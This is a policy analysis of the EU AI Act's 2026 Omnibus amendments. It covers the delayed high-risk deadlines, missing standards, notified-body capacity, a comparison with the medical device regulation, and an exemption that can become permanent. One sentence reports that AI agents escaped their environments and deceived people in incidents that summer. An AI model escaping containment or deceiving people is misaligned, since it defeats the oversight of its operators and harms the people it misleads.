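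The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. It did not yet have legal effect when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July 2026 that "this standard changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. If legislators had kept the old date, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started ten weeks before companies could rely on any standard.

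EN 18286 also covers only part of what companies need. It deals with how a provider organises and documents its work, which is the subject of Article 17 of the AI Act. The requirements for the AI systems themselves, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, are in Articles 9 to 15, and the standards for those are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, gives the state of the main ones in July 2026:

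| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision systems | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
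| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The European Parliament's research service reported in late October that all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development. (The same committee had found time to finish a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.)

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. It was about to enter enquiry in late October 2025, and the Commission cited it almost a year later. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it in spring 2027, about seven months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. A draft that enters enquiry only in 2027 would probably be too late for that date. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and the experts may get faster with practice,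 but the new dates leave little room for another long delay.

### Late guidelines and missing authorities

Without a standard to follow, companies could have used official guidelines to work out what the law requires, but these were late as well. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission listed 12 sets of guidelines it was still preparing. These were to cover, among other things, how to apply the high-risk requirements, how to report serious incidents, what counts as a substantial modification of a system, and how organisations could become notified bodies under the AI Act.

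The most basic guidelines are those on classification, because a company needs to know whether its system is high-risk before it spends money on compliance. The AI Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* notes that the Commission missed that deadline, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) still described a draft on 17 June.

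Some guidance is due late even under the new calendar. The AI Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. Makers of AI-equipped products should get more notice. By August 2027, a year before the rules apply to them, the Commission must explain how to combine the AI Act with other product laws. It must also specify which AI Act duties it can limit because another law already gives equivalent protection.

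The third stated reason was that member states were slow to set up their authorities, which they should have named by 2 August 2025. The Commission's consultations in 2025 revealed delays with these authorities and with the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. Reliable counts of how many member states were ready are scarce. Callahan (2026), in *EU’s AI Act ‘Teeth Pulled’ by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations*, appears to report that nine of the 27 were ready in June 2026, but the article seems to be machine-written, so the figure deserves little weight.

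Missing authorities are a weaker reason for delay than missing standards. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own products, so they can comply without an authority. Missing authorities do weaken enforcement, but governments could have fixed that by appointing them. The governments that were late in doing so were also represented in the Council, which approved the extra time.

Authorities matter more for products that need a notified body, because an authority has to designate that body. Legislators tried to make designation easier by letting a body submit a single application when it seeks designation under both the AI Act and another product law. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already work under laws such as the MDR may also assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for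 product-embedded systems apply, so these bodies will probably need a designation under the AI Act by then.

### What the Commission did not assess

The Commission also argued that applying the rules without standards and guidance would raise costs. It estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. By comparison, it expected that relaxing the duty to train staff in using AI would save them almost €223 million a year.

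These figures come from a staff document, because the Commission carried out no full impact assessment. It described its amendments as technical and wrote that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for the timeline, because the Commission could have compared its mechanism with fixed dates, which legislators later chose, or with a delay for only those requirements that lacked a standard. An assessment could also have estimated the harm to people from unregulated systems during the delay, as well as the savings to companies.

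### Rules that kept their dates

The AI Omnibus left much of the AI Act's timetable unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the Omnibus does not suspend obligations that already applied or move dates it does not specifically mention.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
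| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
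| At least one national test environment ("regulatory sandbox") per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Product-embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators also added a prohibition on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies from 2 December 2026.

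Providers of general-purpose AI models have had to comply with their obligations since August 2025, with a code of practice in place of harmonised standards. This weakens the argument that missing standards made a delay necessary for high-risk systems. The same approach would be harder for those systems, which come from many more companies in very different sectors. But the example suggests that the Commission could have reduced the problem by issuing common specifications or interim guidance for the most important requirements.

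### The pressure for more time

Calls for lighter rules began before anyone had missed a deadline. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed Europe's weak competitiveness partly on excessive regulation. In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, the Commission set out plans to simplify EU law and promised, in its work programme for the year, a digital package by the end of 2025.

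In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause before the AI Act's main obligations applied. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. In September, Draghi also said that the high-risk rules should wait until their drawbacks were better understood.

Several governments also supported a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In October, the leaders of all the member states asked the Commission for ambitious simplification packages, including for digital rules. France and Germany backed a one-year delay for high-risk systems the day before the Commission published its proposal.

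The United States government also objected to European digital regulation. Vice-President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive rules could kill the AI industry. In August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. He was mainly targeting digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and markets, so the threat's influence on the high-risk dates is hard to establish. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) attributes the change in the Commission's policy to a mixture of geopolitical worry, concern about competitiveness and fear of missing out on AI.

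The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025. According to Niestadt, several business representatives wanted a new timeline for the high-risk rules, while small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. A postponement was therefore not the help these companies had requested.

Political pressure alone probably did not cause the delay. In July 2025 the Commission could still hope that CEN and CENELEC would meet the August deadline for standards, and by November it knew that they had not. But the Commission's proposal also included changes unrelated to the missing standards. It would replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff with encouragement from governments, and end the registration of systems that were used in a high-risk area but that providers had themselves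 judged not to be high-risk. Most plausibly, the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid for the duties that depended on them, and the wish for lighter rules made the Commission and legislators more willing to grant a long delay covering every high-risk duty.

### Opponents and critics

Before the Commission released its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions published a letter demanding that it stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. On the day of the proposal, Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules only a year old. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and several other changes, and Amnesty International's technology programme warned that people would have even less protection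 against harmful AI systems.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, argues that the law "should not have happened". In its view, the Commission should have supported the AI Act with guidance, resources and timely work on standards instead of reopening it before important safeguards took effect. This criticism is persuasive for the years before 2025, when more staff and earlier guidance might have prevented the problem. It is less helpful for the choice legislators faced in spring 2026, because nobody could have produced the missing standards by August.

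The critics had more success with other parts of the proposal than with the dates. Legislators kept the registration duty in a simplified form and restored a strict test for when companies may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to look for bias in AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for both. Companies must still take steps to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a particular level. The delay had overwhelming support in the parliamentary committees, perhaps because members who disliked it could see that the standards were not ready.

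The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, also criticised the delay, writing in September 2026 that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the main faults lie in the Act's design. The standards are meant to apply across sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be almost meaningless in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still not have it by the new date.

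Raposo's argument is strongest on the breadth of the standards, because a delay does not make a general text more useful to a hospital. It is weaker on the missing documents, because they can be completed during a delay. The Commission cited the first standard six weeks after Raposo's article appeared. Another of the examples, the computing-power threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, is unrelated to the high-risk dates. Besides postponing the rules, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a function which only adds convenience or improves performance does not normally make a system high-risk. They also moved AI in machinery largely into the separate law on machines.

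The campaign group The Good Lobby stands between the two camps. It welcomes the new ban on AI-generated intimate images as a response to a concrete harm, but says the main test is whether the EU uses the extra time to make the AI Act work for people without large legal departments.

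## Do the AI Act delays have the same causes as the medical device delays?

The causes are only partly the same. EU legislators extended the MDR's transition in 2023 mainly because notified bodies could not have reviewed all the existing devices in time. Most stand-alone AI systems never go to a notified body, and their providers instead lacked standards and guidelines in 2026. AI inside products such as medical devices does depend on notified bodies, so the AI Act could repeat the MDR's problem for those products.

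### Which AI systems need a notified body?

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers. Their paper *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) maps the procedures for each kind of high-risk system.

For most stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider must assess its own compliance (internal control), whether or not standards exist. A company can therefore sell recruitment software before a standard on human oversight exists, at the risk that an authority later reads the law differently. A pacemaker manufacturer, by contrast, needs a certificate before it can sell a new pacemaker.

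Biometric systems are the exception among stand-alone systems. They identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Their providers may choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must review the provider's quality system and technical documentation. (Special rules apply to police, immigration and asylum authorities.)

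AI systems embedded in products go through the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws, such as the one on radio equipment, let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows this for a high-risk system only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

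| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Effect of a missing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, not biometric | The provider | The provider must interpret the law itself |
| Stand-alone, biometric | The provider or a notified body | A notified body becomes compulsory |
| Embedded, where the product law always requires a notified body | A notified body | The assessment becomes more complex |
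| Embedded, where the product law offers a route based on standards | The manufacturer or a notified body | A notified body becomes compulsory |

Late standards can therefore cause a shortage of assessors, because a single unfinished standard is enough to rule out self-assessment. If six standards are still missing and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The real chances are not independent, because the same committee writes the standards, and the Commission could fill a gap with common specifications. Even so, a provider of biometric systems would be unwise to count on self-assessment.

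This uncertainty also makes it risky for certifiers to invest. Many biometric providers can assess themselves if the standards arrive on time, so a certifier that has hired specialists may have few clients. If the standards are late, all of these providers will need a certifier at once. Under the MDR, certifiers at least knew that thousands of manufacturers would need them.

### The causes compared

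| Cause | MDR extension, 2023 | Stand-alone AI systems | Product-embedded AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | A main cause | Relevant only to biometric systems | Probably the main obstacle by August 2028 |
| Standards | Minor | The main cause | Important, partly because gaps increase the need for assessors |
| Authorities | Slow to designate notified bodies | Late, but most providers can comply without them | Late, which also holds up designation |
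| Company readiness | A main cause | Unclear | Unclear |
| Existing products | 21,376 old certificates about to expire | Can stay on sale if their design does not change | Can stay on sale if their design does not change |
| Stated threat | Shortages of life-saving devices | Higher compliance costs | Higher compliance costs |
| Political climate | Broad agreement on more time, with the requirements left intact | A wider campaign for lighter digital rules | A wider campaign for lighter digital rules |

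The biggest difference is how the two laws treat existing products. Without a delay, thousands of medical devices would have lost their approval in May 2024, whereas the AI Act exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. Keeping the AI Act's original deadlines would have affected new systems and major updates, but no company would have had to withdraw an existing, unchanged system in 2026. Many AI providers update their software often, so the exemption helps them less than it would help a maker of surgical instruments.

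The medical device delays were also meant to prevent shortages, whereas in the AI Omnibus the European Parliament and Council cited "a significant increase in implementation costs" and challenges in applying the rules effectively. An employer that cannot buy a new program for ranking applicants can still read the applications, but a surgeon without a suitable heart valve may have no alternative. The case for delaying the rules on stand-alone AI systems was therefore weaker, although the delay was easier to justify because legislators could point out that the standards plainly did not exist.

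National authorities contributed to both delays, but in different ways. Under the MDR, existing authorities took too long over their part of each designation. Under the AI Act, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of AI-enabled devices.

Company readiness is the hardest cause to compare. Notified bodies could count how many device manufacturers had applied and how many files were incomplete. AI providers that use internal control do not apply to anyone, so no such count exists for them. Some may have prepared thoroughly for August 2026, and others may have waited for the delay that business groups were requesting. For the same reason, it will be hard to tell before December 2027 whether they are using the extra time.

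Politics played a larger part in the AI Act's delay than in the medical device delays. In 2023 legislators gave device manufacturers more time but left the MDR's requirements unchanged, and the Commission proposed relaxing them only in December 2025. For the AI Act, the Commission proposed more time and lighter rules together. The political mood may have changed since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had praised the act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents, after cases that summer in which agents escaped their environment and deceived people. Such incidents could make another postponement harder to defend, even though they mostly concern general-purpose models rather than hiring software or medical devices.

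### Can AI notified bodies be ready in time?

The AI Act's rules on notified bodies began to apply on 2 August 2025. Suppose an organisation applied for designation that day and the procedure took as long as it did under the MDR.

| Speed of designation | Date of designation | Compared with 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) | Compared with 2 August 2028 (embedded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR average, 1,041 days | 8 June 2028 | 189 days late | 55 days early |
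| Latest MDR case, 745 days | 17 August 2027 | 107 days early | 351 days early |

At the average speed, the organisation would miss the deadline for biometric systems and have less than two months before the deadline for embedded ones. Even at the faster speed, it might not issue a certificate in time. An organisation designated in August 2027 that took the usual 13 to 18 months for an assessment would issue its first certificates between September 2028 and February 2029, after both deadlines.

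The example's starting date is optimistic. In its comments on the political agreement of May 2026, Team-NB said that almost two years had passed "largely unused" and that designation could begin only after further implementing acts at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. An organisation that applied on 1 February 2027 and needed 745 days would be designated in mid-February 2029, more than six months after the deadline for embedded systems.

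Certifiers of biometric systems are further along. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and that it was the first to receive such an accreditation. DEKRA described itself as now authorised to assess these systems, but accreditation only confirms an organisation's competence. *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a body may carry out assessments under the AI Act only once an authority has designated it and officially informed the Commission and the other member states.

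Designating the first notified bodies was also slow under the MDR. *EC Designates Third Notified Body Under MDR* (Brennan, 2019) reported that three had been designated by August 2019, almost 21 months after applications opened. The Commission had received 52 applications and 33 joint inspections had taken place, so many organisations were interested, but most were stuck in the procedure. At the same pace, the AI Act would have three notified bodies in April 2027.

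Progress may well be faster this time, partly because the AI Act does not require a joint inspection by experts from other countries. An organisation that is already a notified body under another law can also reuse the documents from that designation, and one that works under several product laws needs to apply only once. But the new single application, which covers the AI Act and a product law, will help only where the product law has such a procedure.

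Existing notified bodies may temporarily assess high-risk AI only if an authority has already checked, as part of their existing designation, that they meet certain AI Act requirements, including those on independence and expertise. Most MDR bodies were designated before the AI Act became law, and probably no one examined their knowledge of training data or bias.

It is also unclear when the permission ends. The 18-month limit comes from a recital. The article requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 but does not state that they must stop assessing AI on that day. If they must, a body that applied on the last day and needed 745 days for designation could not assess AI products again until February 2030. If they may continue while an authority examines their application, there would be no gap. The Commission could settle this with brief guidance.

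### Medical devices under both laws

Both the MDR and the AI Act apply to medical AI, but a manufacturer needs only one assessment. The notified body that reviews a tumour detector under the MDR also checks the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data and human oversight. The manufacturer can also combine the two quality systems. According to Team-NB, the AI Omnibus has not changed this integrated procedure.

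The AI Act also adopts the MDR's decision about which devices need outside review. A medical AI system is high-risk only if the MDR requires a notified body for it. Jacobs and colleagues object that this ignores the risks AI can add to a product. Their example is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions on which a patient's life may depend. The MDR puts this software in its highest risk class but does not require a notified body, because the software is custom-made and not an implant. The software is therefore not high-risk under this part of the AI Act.

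The same link means that a change to the MDR can narrow the AI Act's high-risk category. If legislators accept the Commission's plan for lower risk classes and move a type of diagnostic software into class I, that software would normally stop being high-risk AI without any amendment to the AI Act.

#### What an assessor has to understand

A notified body needs people who understand both medicine and machine learning. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) discusses a deep learning system that checks class III devices, such as stents, for manufacturing defects, and assumes that the AI Act treats such a system as high-risk. The AI Omnibus has since excluded systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety, but a system whose failure would endanger patients still qualifies as a safety component.

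To validate an inspection method, device manufacturers often calculate how many tests it must pass without a single missed defect:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability).

The usual target for high-risk inspections is 95% confidence that the method gives the right result at least 99% of the time. Showing this takes 299 tests without an error (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1). A well-run stent factory may have few real defects to test with, in which case industry practice allows artificial ones.

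An experienced device assessor can check this calculation. Under the AI Act, the assessor also has to judge whether the data represent the situations in which the system will work. For example, scratches made in a workshop must look enough like the cracks that occur in production, because a model can learn to recognise the scratches and miss the cracks. Zanon Diaz and colleagues find further differences between the two laws in risk management, explainability and monitoring after deployment.

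Notified bodies will also need approval for particular technologies. The AI Omnibus contains a list of codes that link each body's designation to a product law and to the type of AI it can assess. The list has eight technology codes, including separate ones for text, for images and video, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body that can assess a tumour detector may therefore be unable to assess a medical chatbot. Under the MDR, few notified bodies covered the most complex kinds of device, and the same could happen with the newest kinds of AI.

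#### Three deadlines in one year

The AI Act's deadline for embedded systems, 2 August 2028, falls between the MDR's two deadlines for legacy devices, at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and involves the same notified bodies. If manufacturers keep holding back their MDR files, these bodies will have to review them at the same time as they carry out the first AI assessments. The notified bodies also have fewer staff after the layoffs of 2025.

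Existing devices will add to the work only if their design changes significantly. Suppose a company has sold a program for analysing X-rays under an old certificate since 2019. If it obtains an MDR certificate in autumn 2028 without such a change, it can still rely on the AI Act's exemption. If it replaces the model with a better one at the same time, it will probably have to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act.

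#### The option legislators rejected

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device laws would also have moved the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the requirements are to enter later through the product's own law. According to Medical Device Network, the aim was to reduce duplicated paperwork by assessing medical AI entirely under the MDR and IVDR.

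In the AI Omnibus, legislators moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. Team-NB thinks developers would have faced the same requirements either way, because legislators would have written them into the device laws if they had moved devices to Section B. The choice matters more to notified bodies, which may now need a new designation to assess AI. Under Section B, they could presumably have used their existing one.

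The move might therefore have prevented a bottleneck, but it could also have left a gap in the rules because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the AI Act set no timetable for adding AI requirements to the laws in Section B. Legislators solved this for machinery by ordering the Commission to have equivalent requirements in force by 2 August 2028. They could do the same for medical devices if they return to the question in the negotiations on the MDR. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a conference in Barcelona were still calling for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

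### The warning from 2023

Some researchers saw the parallel before the AI Act was law. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (Gilbert, Anderson et al., 2023) appeared in April 2023, a month after the MDR extension took effect. It argued that a lack of notified bodies and IT systems under the MDR had kept useful products off the market, and that makers of new AI tools, whom the extension did not help, suffered most.

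Gilbert and colleagues then argued that people support regulation only if they trust it, and that they lose that trust when a law blocks products because the authorities are unprepared. Public pressure can then push governments from rules that are too strict to rules that are too weak. The AI Act would need even more expertise than the MDR, and notified bodies had already warned of another shortage. Gilbert and colleagues therefore preferred to regulate medical AI through guidance or common specifications under the MDR instead of a new law.

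They were right that the AI Act would run into trouble because the system around it was not ready. They expected notified bodies to be the source of the trouble, but the 2026 delay had more to do with standards and guidelines. The main test of their prediction about notified bodies will come in 2028. Their claim about trust is plausible and consistent with the revision of the MDR, but they offered no data on how delays affect public support. They also admitted that an impact assessment might not have predicted the MDR's shortage, because capacity depended on whether independent organisations would choose to invest in a demanding approval process, as it still does for AI.

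### Why the comparison can mislead

A sceptic could argue that the MDR is the wrong model for most of the AI Act. A provider of credit-scoring software doesn't have to replace a certificate or wait for an assessor. Policymakers who drew lessons only from the MDR might spend money on training assessors when these providers need clear standards and an authority that answers their questions.

The comparison could also make the AI Act delay look more reasonable than it is. Someone who treats the two delays as equivalent may wrongly assume that the AI Act's original deadlines, like the medical device deadlines, would have taken existing products off the market.

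The AI Act and the medical device rules also take different amounts of time to prepare for. A manufacturer may need years of patient data to show that an implant is safe, while a software company can rerun many of its tests in days once it knows what to measure. Assessment may also become faster, since notified bodies and manufacturers have started using AI in their work, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. It is still unclear how much time this saves, and an assessor who relies on such tools can miss errors.

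These objections are convincing for stand-alone systems other than biometric ones. They are much weaker for AI in medical devices, where the same notified bodies must acquire new expertise and possibly a new designation before manufacturers can sell new products. In 2017 legislators allowed 912 days between the opening of MDR designations and the date the law was due to apply, which proved too short. In 2024, a year after extending the MDR's transition, they allowed 730 days in the AI Act for systems embedded in products. The AI Omnibus has raised this to 1,096 days, only 55 more than the average designation took under the MDR.

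## What could the AI Act delay do to safety and competition?

The AI Omnibus gave standards writers and notified bodies more time, but it also changed which AI systems the high-risk rules will ever cover. The AI Act exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, and the exemption has no end date for private customers. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 can therefore keep selling it without ever meeting requirements that would have applied under the original calendar.

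### How a later date becomes a permanent exemption

The 2024 version of Article 111 of the AI Act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly after that date. The AI Omnibus replaced this fixed date with the day the high-risk rules start to apply. This delayed the cut-off by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by two years for embedded systems, although the rules for embedded systems moved by only one year.

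The exemption also covers the organisations that use these systems, because the act's term "operators" includes them as well as providers. An employer with an exempt hiring tool has no duty under the act to assign a competent person to oversee it or to tell staff it is in use.

Here is how the two calendars treat a tool sold to private employers:

| Hiring tool | Original calendar | After the AI Omnibus |
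|---|---|---|
| First sold in March 2025, never redesigned | Exempt | Exempt |
| First sold in March 2025, significantly redesigned in March 2027 | Must comply from the redesign | Exempt, unless the design changes significantly again after the cut-off |
| First sold in March 2027, never redesigned | Must comply from the start | Exempt |
| First sold in March 2028 | Must comply from the start | Must comply from the start |

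The delay makes no difference to a tool that was first sold in 2025 and is never redesigned. For a tool first sold in March 2027, the 16-month delay becomes a permanent exemption. The vendor could sell a new copy in 2035 and still have no obligations under the high-risk rules, because whether they apply depends on the date of the first sale.

Public authorities get a long delay instead of a permanent exemption. A tool first sold to a public job centre in September 2026 would have had to comply immediately under the original calendar. The provider and the job centre now have until 2 August 2030.

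Under the MDR, by contrast, each extension only postponed a review that manufacturers of old devices must eventually pass. The AI Omnibus cancelled the equivalent step for any system that a company launches before the new cut-off and does not modify afterwards.

Providers of existing generative AI systems did get a deadline for complying with the separate duty to mark the systems' output. The Commission had proposed February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025), but legislators brought it forward to December 2026.

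How long the exemptions last depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital of the 2024 act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment. This part of the definition doesn't fit exempt systems, because they never had such an assessment. If retraining a model on new data doesn't count as a significant change, a vendor could keep an exempt tool up to date for years. If replacing the underlying language model does count, many exemptions will end quickly.

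Suppose that every system on the market is exempt at the cut-off, and that each year providers replace or significantly redesign a share r of those that remain exempt. After t years, the exempt share of the original systems is

(1 − r)^t.

After five years, about 17% are still exempt if r is 30%, and 59% if r is 10%. Nobody will know the real share, because providers do not have to enter exempt systems in the EU database.

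Several critics warned of this before the law was final. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and warned that companies now had a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

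That incentive exists, but it is strongest for products that need few changes, because a vendor that rushes out a tool in November 2027 loses the exemption as soon as it significantly improves the design. Lagodinsky's warning is a prediction that will be hard to test without a register of exempt systems.

### How much can AI change in 16 months?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, the delay for stand-alone systems is long enough for

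16 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.4 doublings,

which is a factor of about 22. The 12-month delay for embedded systems corresponds to a factor of about 10.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated it with more realistic assumptions about how long people take, and it always changed by less than 10%. With a 10% error either way, time horizons would grow by a factor of between about 16 and 31 over 16 months. The time horizons are much less certain than the doubling time, which could also be affected by one possible bias in the human comparison.

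A factor of 22 is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI also performs differently at work than on tests. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than the tasks that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those inside Google.

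None of these figures measures how dangerous a credit or hiring system is. A typical credit-scoring program is a statistical model fitted to past loans. Whether it treats people unfairly depends on the data, the variables and the threshold for refusal, which don't change when a better coding model is released elsewhere. A scoring program from 2025 may get somewhat worse by 2027 if borrowers change and nobody updates it, but it will not become 22 times as hazardous.

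The growth may also carry over poorly to hiring decisions. In METR's tests, models improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They did worse on tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing between job applicants is closer to judgement than to coding, because an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

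The growth matters more for what vendors can sell. A tool that ranks CVs leaves a recruiter to read the best ones, but a more capable successor might search for candidates, interview them and reject most before a person looks at any. If vendors launch such products before December 2027, the exemption will cover systems that make far more decisions on their own than those on sale in August 2026. Rapid progress could also shorten exemptions, since vendors that want to use much better models will have to redesign their products.

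### Frontier models have their own rules

The fastest growth is in general-purpose AI models, and legislators did not postpone the AI Act's separate chapter on them. Their providers must document the models and have a policy on copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, as the online guide by Agent Liability EU explains.

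Many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, such as a model that helps criminals attack computer networks, therefore fall under rules that already apply, so the 2026 delay is not a pause in regulating frontier AI. But the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

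The two sets of rules also can't replace each other. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a large language model may receive technical documentation from the model's provider. But an employer can't learn from that documentation whether the finished tool ranks women or older applicants too low, because that depends on the instructions, data and job descriptions the vendor added. The AI Act does not require the vendor to check this until December 2027.

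The AI Omnibus brings the two closer in one respect by giving the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office could therefore examine both the model and the hiring assistant built on it, but the high-risk duties for the assistant still start in December 2027.

### Which protections do people keep?

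People refused by an automated system still have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It allows a company to make a fully automated decision with serious effects on someone only under certain conditions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

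Sector laws also cover some AI systems. The EU's revised consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, entitle borrowers to have a person review an automated credit assessment. Medical AI still has to comply with the MDR, or with the old directives if it is a legacy device.

Equality law forbids discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program makes the choice. If a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Those facts are hard to get. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer.

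The EU's new product liability directive helps with a different kind of harm. It covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a patient injured by a faulty AI diagnosis may be able to claim compensation. People can claim for injury, property damage or loss of data, but not for discrimination or a lost job opportunity alone. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

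#### What past cases show

The postponed categories include recruitment, credit checks, education, the pricing of life and health insurance, and various public-sector uses, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*.

- **Credit.** In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal prohibited a lender from using a scoring method based on age, sex, first language and place of residence. The lender had refused a man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.
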